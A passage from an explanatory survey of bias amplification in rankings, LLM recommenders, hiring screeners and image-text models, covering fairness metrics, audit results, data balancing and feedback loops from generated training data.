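| 2 | A | 0.63 |
| 3 | B | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.43 |

Each group has half the items, but group A has 1.63 of the 2.56 units of exposure, or about 64%.

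*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) applied fairness criteria to exposure. One of these, demographic parity, requires both groups to have the same average exposure. No order of these four items achieves that. The closest puts A first and last, and gives A 56% of the exposure. But a system can show that order to half its users and the same order with the groups swapped to the other half, so that each group averages 50%. Researchers therefore usually judge exposure over many lists. However, an employer with one vacancy may see only one list, and *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that lists of job candidates may need to be fair individually.

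A merit-based criterion requires exposure to be proportional to relevance, which here means the share of users who would find an item useful. If A's items had an average relevance of 0.9 and B's 0.6, A should get 60% of the exposure. The original list gives it 64%, slightly more than that. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) measures departure from the criterion by dividing each group's exposure by its relevance and comparing the results. Here A gets 1.17 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as B.

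Ranking can turn a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims give the example of six software engineers, three men with relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first. Singh and Joachims report that the women then get 30% less exposure than the men, but the paper's own weights give 45%, even though the women's average relevance is only about 4% lower. Sorting exaggerates small differences much as a classifier does when it always gives the most likely answer.

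Enforcing parity in a nearly identical example reduced the list's usefulness to employers by only 0.4%. But if the women's relevance were close to zero, parity would produce the same mixed order and give about half the places to poor matches. The merit-based criterion avoids this, but it depends on the relevance scores being unbiased. Singh and Joachims point out that the men's small advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased.

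### A viewer who gets only romance

A ranking can also exaggerate a person's own tastes. Steck (2018) gives the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films and wants ten recommendations. If the system knows only the genres, a romance is the better guess for each of the ten places, so the most accurate list may contain only romances. A calibrated list would have about seven romances and three action films. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the methods that followed, credits Steck with the term.

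The usual measure of miscalibration is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(g) × ln [ p(g) / q(g) ]

Here p(g) is genre g's share of the viewer's history and q(g) is its share of the list. The divergence is zero when p and q match. It is infinite if the list leaves out a genre the viewer has watched, so in practice q is mixed with a little of p. With a mixture of 99% q and 1% p, a list of ten romances scores 1.13, a list of eight romances and two action films scores 0.03, and a list of seven romances and three action films scores 0.

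*A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (Kaya and Bridge, 2019) describes a remedy that builds the list one item at a time. Each candidate's score is (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × calibration, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to calibration.

Calibration measures how closely a list of recommendations matches the viewer's own history. If a woman who watches mostly romances is recommended ten romances, the list amplifies a real preference, which can happen without any stereotype. The system is stereotyping her if it fills the list with what it associates with women and ignores what she has watched.

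### The same request with one word added

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, devised a counterfactual test of fairness in which only the user's stated identity changes. They told ChatGPT that the user was a fan of a particular singer or film director and asked for 20 songs or films. They then repeated the request with a description such as "female" or "African" before "fan". The test covered 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, including race, religion, gender and age. They set the temperature to zero so that random sampling would not change the lists.

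One of their three measures of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 that share 12 titles have 28 titles between them, so their score is 12/28, or 0.43. The team averaged the scores for each group and used these averages to calculate two measures of unfairness. SNSR is the range, the highest group average minus the lowest. SNSV is called a variance but is the standard deviation of the group averages. For three groups with averages of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the range is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.04.

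These are some of the results for the ChatGPT of 2023:

| | Most similar group | Least similar group | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, country | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.193 | 0.060 |
| Films, race | 0.491 | 0.325 | 0.166 | 0.062 |
| Films, gender | 0.545 | 0.459 | 0.087 | 0.035 |
| Films, religion | 0.406 | 0.341 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Songs, religion | 0.706 | 0.650 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
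| Songs, gender | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

For race, the list for the least affected group shared roughly 13 of 20 films with the neutral list, and the list for the most affected group shared roughly 10. Among continents, "African" made the lists differ most from the neutral ones, and misspellings such as "Afrian" had a similar effect.

Zhang and colleagues describe the groups whose lists differ most from the neutral list as disadvantaged, but a different list may be just as good. Their measures also miss changes that affect every group equally. If "male" and "female" each changed half the films on the neutral list, the range would be zero. In the table, naming any religion changed the film lists more than naming any gender did, yet religion has the smaller range and so counts as fairer.

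### Counterfactual tests in 2026

The scores for ChatGPT are out of date, but researchers still use the method. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) applied it to job and news recommendations from three small open models. In each request, they included ten items from a real user's history. They asked for recommendations for "him", "her" or "them", or for someone in a role such as "a senior citizen", instead of stating an identity.

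For jobs, the ranges across pronouns were between 0.06 and 0.11, while those across roles were between 0.35 and 0.57. Roles also carry more practical information, since a college student may need different work from a parent of young children. For news, the ranges across roles were close to zero, but only because every role's list had almost nothing in common with the neutral one, so the measure failed in the way described above.

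The team also added three instructions to avoid bias. One reduced the standard deviation across roles in Llama's job recommendations by 74%, but on Gemma all three raised the range across pronouns, from 0.06 to at least 0.17. Some answers overcorrected, and a request with "her" could return mainly news about women.

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compared the lists for two identities directly, without using a neutral list. They gave models from six open families up to 20 books, films or games that a user had liked, and added a sentence such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". They measured the distance between the two lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), giving more weight to the top places. Most distances were between 0.40 and 0.98. Race had the largest effect, and with Mistral-7B the distance for films was 0.98.

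A distance of 0.98 means that nearly every title changed, but two lists can share no titles and still both consist of good romances. Lu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the genres still fitted the user's history. On that score, the largest average gap between two identities was 0.289, for race in book recommendations, with a standard deviation of 0.283. The lists evidently became much worse matches for some users and hardly any worse for others.

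They also tried to remove the identity from the models' internal activity. This reduced the internal difference between the two versions by up to a factor of eight, but the lists became less alike in every condition tested.

### When a different list is useful

A user's identity can be a legitimate part of a request. Someone who asks for films about growing up Muslim wants religion to affect the list, while someone who mentions a wife in passing probably does not want different career advice. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the products models suggest differ significantly by gender and race. Some of that difference may help users looking for hair products, but it would be harder to defend in recommendations of books about investing.

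The longer a user's viewing history, the less a stated gender should change the balance of genres a model recommends. Suppose romances make up 60% of what women watch and 40% of what men watch. For a new user, gender is the only clue, and the best estimates of romance's share differ by 20 points. Now take a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If the group average counts for as much as ten films, the estimate is 69% romance for a woman and 67% for a man. If gender still changes the recommendations a great deal for such a viewer, the model is relying on the group average despite having better evidence about the person.

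One could test this by checking whether stating the user's identity makes the recommendations more accurate. In Rotar and colleagues' experiment, it made them slightly less accurate on average, judged against what the users had actually chosen. But the team assigned every pronoun and role to each user in turn, regardless of who the user really was, so the result doesn't show what a true description would do.

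Accuracy is also too weak a standard for job recommendations. If women have applied for nursing jobs more often than men with the same experience, a list with more nursing jobs may better predict a woman's next application, but this may be because earlier advice and employers steered women towards nursing. The user cannot correct for this because she never sees the engineering job that the model left out. A wrong guess about a film does less harm, so a film recommender can reasonably guess more freely.

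### Whose posts a model selects

A model can favour some groups of content providers without information about who belongs to them. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 posts from Twitter/X by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender, race and politics in a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini each chose ten posts from sets of 100. The team varied the instructions and the amount of information the models received about the post and its author.

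When the models saw only the text, they preferred long, negative and opinionated posts, and most of all posts about news and social issues. Posts on those topics made up 15% of what authors aged 18 to 24 wrote and 49% of what authors over 65 wrote, so the selection favoured older people. The table shows each group's share of the chosen posts minus its share of the posts not chosen, averaged over models.

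| Authors | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | −2.7 |
| Left-leaning | +3.8 |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 |
| Centrist | −4.9 |

Black authors lost 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o mini slightly favoured women. But when asked for controversial posts, the models favoured men by 11.5 points on average.

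This is amplification relative to the pool of posts, and most of it occurred even when the models were not told who wrote them. Adding likes, reposts and follower counts generally enlarged the existing differences, because the models then favored posts that were already popular. Then adding the writers' actual demographics changed little. Hiding identity from a recommender would therefore not have made these selections neutral.

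When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the links between demographics and selection shrank by a median of 33%, but most remained, possibly because the models respond to features of language that the study did not measure. The study counted only whether a post reached the top ten, so differences in exposure within the top ten could widen or narrow these gaps.

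### Hiring: two kinds of screening program

Job applicants are the clearest example of people who depend on their place in a list. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. But research on language models has found bias in opposite directions.

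In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers. For each job description, the researchers kept the 10% of résumés whose numbers were most similar to the description's. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions across nine occupations. Each résumé appeared with different first names associated with Black or White men or women, and the pool contained equal numbers from each group.

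| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |

These percentages count how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. The race result also depends heavily on the choice of names. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in Dolma, the public training corpus. When they chose equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent preference for White applicants may therefore be a preference for common names. Such a preference would still disadvantage applicants with rare names, who in the United States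 are more often Black.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 chat models instead. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or White name, and 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. The table gives the difference in the rate of "yes" answers for some of the models.

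| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants slightly more than employers did in a large field experiment, where the gap was 1.6 points. Every later model either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear racial difference. The later models also either favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, or showed no clear gender difference, as GPT-5.4-mini did.

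Other tests also find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured female candidates. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models given identical résumés under different names rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them. The same models recommended lower pay for women, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man.

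#### Why the directions differ

Wilson and Caliskan's models learned to match related texts, while chat models also go through post-training. Post-training raised the share of women in the OLMo models' stories about workers, and it may have affected hiring decisions in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also suspect post-training, but their evidence for a change over time is thin because GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023. Size or design may also matter, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion showed no clear gap.

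GritLM, one of the models Wilson and Caliskan tested, can both compare texts and write answers. Neither team gave it the same résumés in both ways, which would have shown how much of the conflict comes from the form of the task.

Context also changes the size of the gap. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but no longer did. Neutralising the directions for race and gender inside the open models reduced the gaps to below 2.5%. The same kind of intervention had made Lu and colleagues' lists less alike. The results may differ because a yes-or-no decision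 leaves much less room for change than an open request for ten titles.

The wording of a job advertisement also matters. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six open models played job seekers and rated their interest in advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording hinted that some people were unwelcome, ratings were lowest for Black personas, at about 6.8, and gender made almost no difference. An adviser built on such a model might steer Black users away from these jobs before they apply.

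Most of these tests compare one group with another, so they can miss an effect that both groups share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found two such effects by adding résumés without names. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, than when it had none, and another model rated a well-qualified candidate higher when either kind of name was present.

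### People who follow a biased list

Companies often have a person make the final choice, partly in the hope that they will notice a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all were men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the team discarded any trial in which a participant chose him, leaving 1,955 of 2,300 trials. It then dropped some early trials in which an error had changed how often the AI recommended each group, leaving 1,526.

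Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. The team took the moderate level of bias from a test of the same three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had studied, and also used the same bias in reverse. At the severe level, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Since participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, they had to favour one group. The table shows how often they favoured the White group.

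| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% to 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately against White | 24% to 26% | 25% | 23% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

People followed moderately biased AI recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only a little. Their choices were no more skewed than the recommendations, but they differed greatly from the choices people made without AI, whichever group the AI favoured.

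The 90% figure can mislead, because even participants who accepted both White candidates had to add one from the other group. For high-status jobs, severe bias raised the White candidates' share of interviews from about 50% to 63%. If there had been only two places, following the recommendations just as often could have left the other group with almost no interviews.

The participants were not professional recruiters, and language models had written the work histories. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), senior author Caliskan says that data on real hiring are almost impossible to obtain. Recruiters might look more closely if they had more time and a personal stake in the result, or less closely if they had hundreds of applications to review.

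Distrusting the recommendations gave participants only limited protection from their bias. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates, even participants who called them poor were 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority for high-status jobs. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to increase the choice of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%. However, the separate comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that bias training can correct for a skewed list.

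## Changing the corpus: filtering, enlarging, balancing and adding generated data

Girrbach and colleagues' audit of LAION-400M did not establish whether the data cause a model's skew or only predict it. Retraining a model on altered data can test this. Developers routinely filter, enlarge or balance a corpus, or add material generated by other models, and a few teams have measured how these changes affect stereotypes.

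### What OpenAI's filter removed

Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that this filtering unexpectedly increased the share of men in images generated from the prompt "a ceo". To check the filter, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The copy trained on the full data generated more men than women for that prompt, while the other generated almost only men.

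OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the filter's classifiers were also biased. It had set the classifiers to catch nearly all prohibited pictures, even if that meant removing acceptable ones. They removed about 5% of the collection, mostly pictures that broke no rule. OpenAI gave the same two explanations in its account of DALL·E 3 a year later.

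The filter screened only the pictures, so OpenAI could use the captions to measure its effect. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, women's share would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. For an occupation that started at 15% women, the same rates would leave 14%. These changes are far too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. Either the filter removed many more of the women in business pictures than of women in general, or the generator magnified a small change. It is unclear which happened, because OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures.

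The company's remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more during training. In its own example, half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of what is left, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture is

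weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

Dogs make up 1/2 of the full dataset and 1/3 of the filtered one, so the probability that a picture of a dog came from the full dataset is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%. Each dog picture therefore gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat picture a weight of 0.75, half as much, so dogs again make up half of the weighted data.

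OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would detect only broad categories that the filter had made less common, such as pictures of women. A perfect classifier would learn exactly which pictures the filter removes and give every remaining picture the same weight, which would correct nothing.

With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their values in the full data. A copy of GLIDE fine-tuned with the weights also produced pictures much closer to those of the unfiltered copy. Reweighting undid the effect of the filter, but it did not correct the web's skew in the full dataset, which already led to mostly male pictures of CEOs.

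The comparison is well designed to test cause, because the two copies differed only in their data. Its weakness is the measurement, which consists of word counts and OpenAI's description of some pictures.

Filtering image-text pairs by their images can also miss harmful captions. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and colleagues (2023) removed pairs from LAION according to how unsafe the image looked. Even at strict settings, the remaining captions contained traces of hateful and aggressive text, and a model trained on those pairs would still learn from that text.

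### Larger collections and curated ones

A larger random sample of the same web pages would have roughly the same proportions as a smaller one, so the skew in a collection should change with size only if developers gather or filter the extra material differently, as they often do. LAION's developers accepted looser matches between picture and caption for the two-billion-pair English collection than for LAION-400M, and Birhane and colleagues found that hateful content rose by nearly 12% from the smaller collection to the larger. *Data Matters Most* also found stronger skews in models trained on the larger collection. But comparing two collections cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences.

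Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public CLIP-type models trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They mostly measured how much the models rely on spurious correlations, which are clues that often accompany the right answer but don't determine it. Such reliance only partly overlaps with stereotyping. In one test, models judge whether celebrities have blonde hair, and gender is the misleading clue because few of the blonde celebrities are men. In a harder test, they identify the type of car in composite pictures, where the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can both suggest the wrong answer.

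On both tests, a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. A model that is right about 95% of blonde women, 60% of blond men and more than 60% of every other group scores 60%. The table shows the rank correlations with these scores and with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test.

| | ImageNet | Hair colour | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
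| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Bigger models were better at recognising objects but hardly any better at ignoring two misleading clues at once. When two models differed only in size, the larger one was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on cars, although it did better on cars about as often as it did worse. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. The amount of training data still moderately predicted performance, even on the hardest test.

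They also report that curated data, which developers have selected for quality, improved scores by up to 25 points over unfiltered data of similar size. That figure comes from one pair of datasets and one test. Other pairs from the same study give a more mixed result:

| Curated and unfiltered dataset | Hair colour | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B | 78.0% and 77.7% | 78.7% and 54.1% |
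| MetaCLIP2-2.5B and CommonCrawl-2.5B | 84.2% and 77.7% | 49.7% and 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B | 81.1% and 52.7% | 62.0% and 62.0% |

Models trained on the datasets behind the 25-point gain score almost the same on hair colour, the only one of the two tests that involves people. DataComp models, by contrast, have a 28-point advantage on hair colour and none on cars. These are averages over different sets of models, so differences in model design may explain part of any gap. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25 points to curation alone, but the averages can't establish that. Curation evidently can matter a great deal, but a method that removes one misleading clue may leave another in place. None of these scores measures whether a model links nursing to women.

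### Balancing gender and occupation

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran the retraining test that the LAION-400M audit lacked. For *CLIP the Bias*, they trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and balanced versions of WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web pictures. They measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one gender, which they tested by having a model choose between "man" and "woman" for ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people. Association bias is the difference in how strongly a model matches an occupation to pictures of men and to pictures of women.

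Their method gives every picture a probability, q, of staying in the dataset. Let s be 1 if the picture shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, let π be the target share of women, and let y be 1 if it shows, say, a pilot. The method looks for probabilities that bring two averages close to zero:

average of q × (s − π) and average of q × (s − π) × y

Suppose a collection shows 600 men, 60 of them pilots, and 400 women, 10 of them pilots. If we keep all the women, 10 of the male pilots and 390 of the other 540 men, we have 400 people of each gender, with 10 pilots in each group. Both averages are then zero for a target of 50%. Many web pictures show no people, and the real method dropped only about 10% of the data.

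The team made a third version of the data to weaken indirect links as well, such as the one from cockpits to machines to men. This version also removed the link between gender and related words that a language model had suggested, such as "computer" and "briefcase".

Balancing reduced both the general preference for one gender and the links between gender and occupation. Training on more of the original data did not reduce the general preference, and it strengthened the links. Adding the list of related words to balancing reduced the general preference further but left the links stronger than plain balancing did, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

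#### Which skews came back

To see how long the benefit lasts, the team switched some models from balanced to original data, or the reverse, after 10% or 90% of training. The general preference for one gender depended heavily on the data used last, even if only for the final tenth of training. A short period of balanced training at the end therefore reduces this preference well, but a short return to the original data brings it back. The links between gender and occupation changed more slowly and depended on how much of the training used balanced data, with little effect from whether that part came first or last.

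Anyone who adapts a published model by training it further on ordinary web data could quickly undo the balance between "man" and "woman", and would reduce the improvement in occupations more gradually. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

These experiments are the best evidence in this field that the data cause part of the skew, because the team changed only which pictures a model trained on and repeated each setup with three random seeds. They also show how much skew can remain. In a later experiment, the team trained SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, on 10 billion examples, then showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. The table gives the gap between the genders, in percentage points, for the occupation with the largest gap.

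| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the gap. The remaining gap may come from the data rather than the model. The automatic labels for gender and occupation contain errors, so the balanced data were probably less balanced than they appeared. Indirect links that the word list missed could also account for some of the remaining gap.

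#### The cost in quality

Balanced CLIP models became better at classifying pictures and worse at matching pictures to captions. The team traced both effects to balancing, which removes pictures of people and so leaves proportionally more pictures of objects. This helps on tests such as ImageNet, which contain few people, and hurts on COCO, where more than 40% of examples involve people.

This drawback did not appear in the SigLIP experiment, for which the team had also discarded pairs whose caption fitted the picture poorly. With balancing, the model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures for which it ranked a correct caption in its top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. The model, the filtering and the amount of training had all changed since the CLIP experiments, so it's unclear which of them made the difference. Balancing did not make the CLIP models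 noticeably worse at telling men from women, so they had not simply lost the ability to recognize gender.

### Three generations of generated data

People now post large amounts of model-generated text and images, and later models may train on them. If each model amplifies the skew in its training data, the skew could grow from one generation to the next. Whether it does depends on how faithfully each model reproduces its data and how much human-made material remains in the corpus.

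Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in a set of human-made pictures. The first generator trains on those pictures, and the second and third each train on the previous generator's output. A faithful sampler reproduces the 30% share, while a sharpened sampler squares the odds. A language model does this at a temperature of 0.5, and guidance does roughly the same in image generators. In the last row of the table, half of the training pictures for the second and third generators are human-made.

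| Women among the engineers drawn | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Sharpened sampling | 16% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Sharpened sampling, half human pictures | 16% | 8% | 5% |

When the training data contains only generated pictures, women have practically disappeared by the third generation. When half the pictures are human-made, women's share keeps falling for a while but settles at about 4%.

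Faithful sampling keeps the share constant only on average. If each generation trained on 100 pictures, chance would typically move the share by about 5 points per generation. Small groups are more likely to disappear. A group that makes up 1% of the people has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 pictures, and if the next model trains only on those, the group stays absent. With millions of pictures, such losses affect only very rare groups.

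#### When feedback stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on how far such a loop can go. In their setting the dataset grows in rounds, and each round adds m examples that people have labelled and k that the latest model has labelled. If a model never exceeds the skew in its training data by more than δ, then no later model exceeds the skew in the human data by more than

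δ × (m + k) / m

The reason is easiest to see once the loop has settled. Let h be the human share of the new data, m / (m + k), and let e be the amount by which the model's skew exceeds the human one. Only the model's part of the data carries this excess, so the excess in the training data is (1 − h) × e. The model adds at most δ to that, so e ≤ (1 − h) × e + δ, which simplifies to e ≤ δ / h. The limit is twice δ with half human data and five times δ with 20% human data. In the example of the engineers, sharpening never lowers a share by more than about 15 points, so the limit with half human pictures is about 30 points, and the actual fall is about 26.

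The limit is useful only if δ is small. Taori and Hashimoto tested this on a set of small pictures, half of which showed dogs. The first model reproduced that share closely, and after 90 rounds with 80% model-labelled data, the share labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The result was very different on imSitu, the set of activity photographs on which earlier researchers had first measured amplification. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that figure was 97% with 80% model-labelled data and 95% with 50%. For activities skewed towards men, the share labelled as men also grew.

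The output rule made a similar difference in text. Taori and Hashimoto had a small language model complete sentences and counted quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing. When the model sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the predicted limit.

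Image generators also sample, but their outputs can still differ from the proportions in the training data. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained generators on handwritten digits, of which 90% were sixes and 10% nines. The shallowest network nearly matched those shares, but deeper ones drew too many sixes. The generators took no prompt, so guidance towards a prompt cannot have caused the excess. In a feedback loop, a deeper network would start with a larger δ.

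#### Replacing real pictures with generated ones

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found that adding generated pictures to the training data did not always make a new model more stereotyped. They took two collections of captioned pictures and replaced the pictures, 20% at a time until all were replaced, with ones that Stable Diffusion generated from the original captions. They then trained an open version of CLIP on one collection, which had about 2.8 million pictures, and two captioning models on the other.

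As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap between men and women narrowed in how often CLIP found the right picture for a caption. The gap between age groups widened, the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same, and about half of the CLIP results showed no clear trend. On LIC, which measures what captions reveal, one captioning model's skin-tone score rose from 1.1 to 3.1. The other model scored 2.2 both with no generated pictures and with only generated pictures.

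Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The original collections may already have been as skewed as Stable Diffusion's pictures, so replacing one with the other changed little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which left less for a model to learn about gender or age. If the blurring explains the smaller gender gap, that result may not recur with newer generators.

The prompts are probably another reason. Chen and colleagues used full captions, and Stable Diffusion amplified bias least with such prompts in Seshadri and colleagues' study. A web full of pictures made from short prompts could have a stronger effect. The experiment also replaced images only once, so it provides little evidence about repeated cycles of generating images and training on them.

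Studies that follow models over several generations also disagree. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that performance and fairness declined as models trained on the output of earlier ones. According to *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?*, their classifiers increasingly favoured one label. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) reports that the change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator. This is expected from the limit on feedback, since δ can differ with all three.

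#### A language model trained on its own biographies

In the most direct test on text, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 occupations. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those and repeated the process for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of each text. In another, it wrote whole biographies, given three real ones as examples. A control model kept training on the human texts.

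After each round, the model had to choose between a person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each occupation, the researchers subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They then took the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps extra weight. The table shows the result in percentage points.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
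|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies (control) | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| The model's continuations | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| The model's whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

The control makes this good evidence that the generated text, and not just the extra training, widened the gap. In two further experiments, each round started again from an earlier version of the model and only the generated text carried over. The gap still rose, to between 14 and 20 points. Some of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. With the continuations, the model began 9 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses and ended 43 points less accurate. For other occupations, the gap rose and fell without a clear trend. The gap for physicians went from 15 points to 29, then to 15, 5, 44 and 12, so the figure for any one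 round deserves little weight.

When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap rose and then fell almost to where it had started. It fell because the model was getting worse overall, and a model that increasingly guesses makes similar errors for men and women. Over the same rounds, its accuracy on occupations fell from 80% to 72%, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge dropped to 25%, about the level of random guessing.

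Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of deterioration appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the general knowledge score barely moved. They also note that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, kept improving. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing is easier for it to predict than human writing, so the improvement doesn't show that the model was getting better at human language.

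The later rounds contained no human text apart from the opening words of the continuations. This is close to the worst case in Taori and Hashimoto's formula, because the limit grows without bound as the human share approaches zero. A developer who kept adding human biographies in every round should see a smaller effect, though the experiment did not test this.
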